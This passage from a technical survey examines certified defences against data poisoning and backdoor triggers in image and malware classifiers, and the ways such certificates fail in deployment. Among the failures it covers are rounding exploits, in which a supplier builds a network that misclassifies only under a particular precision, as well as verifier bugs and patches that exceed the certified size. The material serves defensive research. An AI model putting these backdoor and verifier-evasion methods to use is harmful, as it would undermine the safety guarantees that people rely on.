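| Feature partition aggregation | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |
| PECAN without abstention | 25.47% | 74.53% | | 89.15% |

PECAN abstained on 56.42% of the programs in the clean test set, and this high rate follows from the formula. Altering 600 programs counts as 1,200 changes, so the margin $N_1 - N_2 - N_3$ must be at least 2,400. With two classes, at least 2,700 of the 3,000 networks must therefore have a certificate for the same label, although each network learned from only about 200 programs.

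The attack probably did not cause the remaining 2.19%. Both the poisoning and the trigger were within the limits of the guarantee, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the original version of each malware program the same wrong label.

CROWN-IBP alone returned more wrong labels. If the verifier is sound, the network had already misclassified the original malware in those cases, but poisoning may have caused that mistake, because the single network has learned from all the poisoned examples. The results for smaller triggers also show that a low rate of wrong labels can be misleading:

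| Features the trigger can change | No defence: wrong label | CROWN-IBP alone: wrong label | CROWN-IBP alone: abstains | PECAN: wrong label | PECAN: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.75% | 17.01% | 34.72% | 3.82% | 46.74% |
| 2 | 44.26% | 8.81% | 50.84% | 3.38% | 61.34% |
| 3 | 67.16% | 6.64% | 64.49% | 2.19% | 68.35% |

As the attack gets stronger, the verifier has to cover more changes, so it finds fewer proofs and the system abstains more often. This may be partly why CROWN-IBP seems to do better against stronger attacks. For one-feature triggers, CROWN-IBP produced about as many wrong labels as no defence, and its figure had a standard error of 7.48 points.

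Heuristic filters struggled because the poisoned programs were rare. Isolation Forest removed 73,961 training examples, of which only 146 were poisoned. MDR, which the paper describes as the best heuristic defence on EMBER at the time, removed 647 examples, none of them poisoned.

### Adding noise to the training data

Randomized smoothing can also cover poisoning if random noise is added to the training set as well as the test input. *RAB* (2020) takes this approach and claims to be the first certification process for backdoor attacks. Its guarantee holds only if the Euclidean size of the attacker's changes stays within a limit.

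BagFlip combines noise with random sampling. For each of 1,000 networks, it draws a small number of training examples at random and changes each feature to a different random value with some probability. It adds the same kind of noise to the test input and then takes a vote among the networks. Sampling alone removes much of the attacker's influence. If 0.5% of the MNIST images are poisoned and each network draws 100, about 61% of the networks train on no poisoned images.

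The proof depends on how much the attacker can change the probability of each random outcome. In an example from *BagFlip*, four possible outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 on the original data and 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on the attacker's data. Suppose that training on the original data leads to the label "cat" 95% of the time. In the worst case, the other 5% all falls within the fourth outcome, whose probability the attacker has quadrupled, so other labels rise to 20% and "cat" drops to 80%. With two classes, the certificate holds only if the worst-case probability of "cat" stays above one half.

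The table shows results for one-pixel triggers on pairs of classes. The BagFlip rows use 30% noise.

| Data and method | Clean accuracy | Certified, no poisoning | Certified, with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, RAB | 100.0% | 74.4% | 0% (1.5% poisoned) |
| MNIST, BagFlip | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% (1.5% poisoned) |
| CIFAR-10, RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% (0.1% poisoned) |
| CIFAR-10, BagFlip | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% (0.1% poisoned) |

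This comparison puts RAB at a disadvantage because a Euclidean ball large enough to contain every one-pixel change also contains faint changes spread over many pixels. RAB therefore has to prove more than BagFlip does.

On the full CIFAR-10 and EMBER datasets, BagFlip could certify almost no poisoning combined with triggers, because networks for these tasks don't tolerate much noise in their training data and the proof is weak with little noise. The guarantee is also probabilistic, and the 1,000 networks can make only a fixed number of predictions at the stated confidence of 99.9% before the owner has to train new ones. On MNIST, training them took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and computing the table of certified radii took another two. An earlier smoothing method, FeatFlip, would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory for its table on the full MNIST dataset.

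### Splitting the features or checking the finished model

Feature partition aggregation (FPA), which Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced in 2023, divides the features, instead of the training examples, among several networks. Each network trains on every example but uses only its share of the features. If a trigger always changes the same three features, it can affect at most three networks, however many training examples contain it. If eight networks would all vote for the correct label without the trigger, that label still wins by at least five votes to three.

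FPA did better than PECAN against XBA because that attack uses a small, fixed trigger and tabular data remain useful when split up. With three different triggers, FPA's abstention rate rose from 65.00% to 86.65%. FPA abstained on every BadNets image because an 8-by-8 patch touches so many pixels that each network could be given only 4 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. According to *PECAN*, FPA's guarantee also excludes attacks that change training labels or insert or delete examples.

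CBD, a certified backdoor detector from 2023, uses a small set of clean examples to check whether a trained classifier contains a backdoor, so its user doesn't need the training data or control over training. Its certified detection rate is higher than PECAN's certified accuracy, but the two guarantees are different, so this doesn't make CBD a better defence. Detecting a backdoor lets the user reject the model, whereas PECAN has to return correct labels from poisoned data.

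### Carrying intervals through training

Bound propagation can cover training without an ensemble. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) treats training and the final prediction as one long calculation and applies interval arithmetic to all of it. Every value in the training set starts as an interval. A forward pass gives an interval for the loss, and a backward pass gives one for each gradient. The first update turns every weight into an interval, which becomes an input to the next step. At the end of training, these intervals contain every set of weights that the attacker could have produced. The last step is IBP on the test input, with intervals for the weights as well as the input. If the correct label scores highest for every combination of weights and input within these intervals, neither the poisoning nor the trigger can change the prediction.

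Lorenz and colleagues call FullCert the first end-to-end certifier with deterministic bounds, although PECAN had already given a deterministic guarantee against poisoning and triggers together. FullCert adds a guarantee for a single, normally trained network. It also covers a different attacker, who may change every training example but only slightly.

The difficulty is that the intervals grow at every step. Gradient descent updates a weight $\theta$ by subtracting the gradient $g$ times a learning rate $\lambda$. Subtracting one interval from another adds their half-widths:

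$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \lambda g_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\theta_{k+1}} = r_{\theta_k} + \lambda\, r_{g_k} .$$

The half-width can therefore never shrink, even when training pulls all the possible weights towards the same value. For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, which should match a target that the attacker can move by up to $\epsilon$. The gradient of half the squared error is $w$ minus the target. If training starts from a known weight with $\lambda = 0.1$, each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the target, so the attacker's influence on it never exceeds $\epsilon$. But $w$ appears in both the old weight and the gradient, and interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated, so it multiplies the old half-width by 1.1 when the true factor is 0.9.

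| Steps | True half-width | Half-width from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10\epsilon$ | $0.10\epsilon$ |
| 10 | $0.65\epsilon$ | $1.6\epsilon$ |
| 50 | $0.99\epsilon$ | $116\epsilon$ |
| 100 | $1.00\epsilon$ | $13{,}780\epsilon$ |

This is the same dependency problem, compounded over all of training. Lorenz and colleagues show that the bounds can start to diverge once the weights' intervals include the optimum, because the sign of the gradient is then uncertain. They recommend few steps and a small learning rate, but a smaller learning rate usually requires more steps. In their tests at $\epsilon = 0.01$, certified accuracy was highest, at 75%, with a learning rate of 1.0, and was 71% with a learning rate of 0.01.

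FullCert's experiments use very small problems. On Two-Moons, points in two interlocking half circles, it certified 75% of the test points at $\epsilon = 0.001$ with training from scratch. On telling MNIST 1s from 7s, it certified 60% at $\epsilon = 0.0001$, where guessing would be right about half the time. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that radius is about a fortieth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so the original is the only 8-bit image in the threat set. Pretraining on 100 clean examples raised certified accuracy, but the owner then has to trust those examples.

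Lorenz and colleagues identify the loose bounds as the main limit. On Two-Moons, average certified accuracy fell from 82.2% at $\epsilon = 0.001$ to 36.7% at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Computation is a smaller obstacle. In separate tests, training with intervals took about 15 times as long as normal training on Two-Moons and five times as long on MNIST, but they attribute most of the slowdown to less optimised software.

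*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to an attacker who can tamper with only $n$ examples. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, also keeps an interval for every weight but uses a version of CROWN to bound the gradients. For each training batch, it first bounds the gradients on the unaltered examples, allowing for the effect of earlier poisoning on the weights. It then adds the $n$ largest extra changes that poisoning could cause in this batch.

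The attacker may change features and labels by a limited amount, or insert and remove whole examples. An inserted example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training must then clip every example's gradient to a fixed maximum. The rest of training stays the same, and the analysis also applies to optimisers such as Adam. Given the weight intervals, a verifier can bound a backdoor's success by searching over the weights instead of over training sets.

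Sosnin and colleagues note that their bound can also be loose, because it takes the worst $n$ examples separately for each weight, while the attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. IBP's bound for scattered pixels has the same weakness, but in training the error carries into every later step.

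## When does a certificate fail in a deployed system?

A deployed system can mislabel a certified input if the system's arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in the proof, if the verifier has a bug, or if the attacker does something outside the threat set.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Most proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers. Computers store them as floating-point numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. Between $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) and $2^{25}$, the common 32-bit format can store only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again. Szász and colleagues use this to show how precision changes a result:

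$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{in 32-bit arithmetic,} \\ 1 & \text{in 64-bit arithmetic.} \end{cases}$$

The result also depends on the order of operations. If a 32-bit processor subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

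These differences are tiny in an ordinary network, so they can change the label only if the margin is also tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. They took an image that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find an altered image with almost the lowest possible margin, and changed its pixels in random steps of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$, staying inside the threat set, until the running network gave a wrong label.

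Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions, and it worked in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method, accounted for 32 of the successes. They had brought each image to the edge of certification, so the overall success rate of about a quarter doesn't apply to certified images in general. The last step always succeeded when the running network computed a margin below $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$ and never when the margin was above $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

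Loose bounds give some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard misled CROWN with a network they built for the purpose, which had a margin of only $10^{-7}$. They point out that extra layers could scale up the network's scores so that they look normal.

A dishonest supplier can do much more damage by exploiting rounding. Szász and colleagues gave an MNIST network an extra neuron that computes a sum like the one above, and made the network misclassify images when the result matches the one produced by a particular precision or order of operations. One such network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time.

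All ten verifier set-ups tested, including three of β-CROWN, falsely certified images for a network with a precision trigger and for one that responds to a rare order of additions. The rare order did not occur in any of the eight environments tested, so the second result shows a possible failure that was not observed in use.

### Remedies and their costs

With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In 32-bit arithmetic, this puts $2^{24} + 1$ between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 2$. Subtracting $2^{24}$ gives $[0, 2]$, which contains both results above. Outward rounding widens the bounds slightly and adds computation, though Jia and Rinard don't measure either effect.

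Outward rounding in one order doesn't cover every other order. Consider

$$1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24} .$$

Adding from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gives an exact result at every step, so the interval is $[2, 2]$. But a processor that starts with $2^{24}$ loses both 1s and returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that IBP is sound for a deployed network if IBP uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the network. The owner must therefore fix the order, which rules out software that rearranges calculations unpredictably to save time. Bounding the output for every order would require finding the orders that give the lowest and highest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

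Some verifiers could use exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard expect this to be too slow, and the network would also have to run in exact arithmetic, but they found no deep-learning library that supports it. They also reject verifying at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. This margin may help in practice, but it does not guarantee robustness because a network can amplify rounding errors.

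Another remedy is to restrict the network to coarser numbers before verifying it. If all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the computed sum is off by at most $E$, and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, rounding it to the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ recovers the exact sum, regardless of the order in which the terms are added. But researchers know less about training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

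### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier's code can be wrong even if its method is sound. Competition organisers usually discover a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so they may miss errors on difficult tasks. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every task in a vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could refute these results, but they later turned out to be unsound.

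Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built tasks for which they already knew a counterexample, so any proof of robustness on one of these tasks must be false. They picked a random point near the edge of an input's threat set and trained a network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training the network to resist attacks on the rest of the set. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

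| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | Two with average pooling | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | Two with average pooling | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh units, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
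| Marabou, 2024 version | None (no support for transformers) | 0 |
| PyRAT | None (no support for transformers) | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces small squares of values with their averages. The library assumed that the step between squares always equals their width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

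None of the tools gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. This is only mildly reassuring, because the networks have at most 75 inputs and a tool that runs out of time returns no result.

Rounding can make it hard to tell whether a proof is false. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for all 50 of that year's SoundnessBench tasks, while NeuralSAT claimed proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. The organisers accepted these 30 proofs when they required counterexamples to violate the property exactly, but counted them as errors when they allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

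Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for the 2026 competition. The organisers recomputed each counterexample's output with fixed software versions. If a counterexample violated the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to refute another tool's proof. In the main track, α,β-CROWN received one penalty (on a SoundnessBench task), nnenum received 58 and NeuralSAT received 94. These totals include penalties for missing counterexamples, so the number of false proofs may be lower.

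Ladner and colleagues describe requiring verifiers to output checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Users would then have to trust only the proof checker. According to Zhou, Shen and colleagues, existing work on such proofs is tied to specific verifiers. Mistakes can also occur before anyone writes code. For example, PatchGuard's published test for positive thresholds and PECAN's radius formula both overstate the guarantee in some cases.

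### Larger patches and several patches

PatchGuard's proof requires a mask window that covers every feature the patch can reach. For BagNet-17 and a patch $p$ pixels wide, the window is $\lceil (p + 16)/8 \rceil$ features wide, so a defender who expects patches up to 32 pixels wide uses a 6-by-6 window. The table shows the effect of a larger patch.

| Actual patch width | Window needed | Features the patch can corrupt | Left unmasked by a 6-by-6 window |
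|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 6 by 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 33 to 40 pixels | 7 by 7 | 49 | at least 13 |
| 41 to 48 pixels | 8 by 8 | 64 | at least 28 |
| 64 pixels | 10 by 10 | 100 | at least 64 |

One extra pixel in the patch is enough to invalidate the proof, because the proof puts no limit on the evidence an attacker can add at an unmasked feature. In the earlier six-feature example, suppose the patch reaches the first three features but the mask still covers only two. At each of those three features, the attacker sets the evidence for the true class to 0 and for the wrong class to 50. After masking, the wrong class has total evidence of 52 and the true class has 3. PatchGuard++ also fails because every mask leaves at least one 50 in place, so all its predictions agree on the wrong label and it raises no alert.

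Two small patches can have the same effect. If they corrupt only the first and last features, no two-feature window covers both, even though the number of corrupted features is no higher than expected. A defence against several patches needs a separate proof, such as the one for the version of PatchCleanser that uses pairs of masks.

Overestimating the patch size does much less harm than underestimating it, since an oversized window only slightly reduced the share of ImageNette images that PatchGuard certified. A defender who is unsure of the size should therefore choose the larger window.

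### Changes before resizing or cropping

Certificates usually cover changes to the network's input, but an attacker may alter the scene or the original photograph. Suppose the system shrinks each photograph by a factor of four by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. A 128-pixel patch becomes 32 pixels wide if it lines up with the blocks. If it starts one pixel later, it touches 33 blocks in each direction, and the 6-by-6 window is too small.

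Enlarging a crop can make a sticker exceed the patch size that a certificate covers. Suppose a car's software finds a road sign in a camera image, cuts out a region 56 pixels wide and enlarges it to 224. A sticker 9 pixels wide in the camera image becomes at least 36 pixels wide, which exceeds a 32-pixel limit even though the sticker may cover less than 0.01% of the camera image. The sticker may also shift the crop, which can change every pixel the classifier receives.

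Resizing can enlarge a small perturbation when the filter has negative weights, which some methods use to keep edges sharp. A plain average can't do this because its weights are positive and add up to 1. One common cubic filter computes a value halfway between pixels from four neighbours in a row, with weights of $-1/16$, $9/16$, $9/16$ and $-1/16$. If the attacker moves each neighbour by 2/255 in the worst direction, the new value moves by 2.5/255. A certificate at a radius of 2/255 doesn't cover this change. To cover it, the verifier must treat the resizing step as part of the network or use a larger radius.

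### Changes to the model after certification

Developers often fine-tune a network on new data or quantise it (store its weights with fewer bits). Both change the function that the verifier checked. The two-input network from the earlier sections has a margin of 1.5 on the unaltered input and at least 0.5 within the threat set. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the constant in its last layer from 0.5 to −0.1. The lowest margin within the threat set is then −0.1, so an attack exists. Testing on unaltered inputs would not reveal it, because the network still classifies the unaltered input correctly, with a margin of 0.9.

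The simplest remedy is to certify the weights after all such changes. A verifier can also give each weight an interval wide enough to include its quantised value, but this loosens the bounds. Alternatively, if a verifier has proved a margin of at least 0.25, the owner can show that the certificate still holds by proving that quantisation lowers the margin by less than 0.25 everywhere in the threat set. Measuring the change on a few test images doesn't prove this.

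### What to ask for

Someone judging a claim of certified robustness should ask for:

- The threat set, in numbers. For faint perturbations, this means the radius and whether it applies before or after preprocessing. For patches, it means the largest size, the permitted shapes and the number of patches.
- The type of guarantee. The system may promise the correct label, an unchanged label, or the correct label or an alert, either with certainty or with a stated probability. If it can raise alerts, the claim should include the alert rate on unaltered images. It should also say whether the guarantee allows for poisoned training data.
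- The exact model and preprocessing. The certified weights should be those in the deployed system, after any fine-tuning or quantisation, with the same resizing and cropping.
- The arithmetic and the verifier. This includes the precision, hardware and software of the deployed system, the version of the verifier, and whether its bounds allow for rounding and different orders of operations.
- The test set. The claim should state how many images the developers tested, how they chose them, and whether they also used them to choose the training settings.
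- The share of inputs without a certificate, and the reasons. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 2/255$. Of all the test images, the network misclassified 16.46% without an attack and the verifier timed out on 6.58%. The remaining 10.92% were correctly classified images for which an attack exists.
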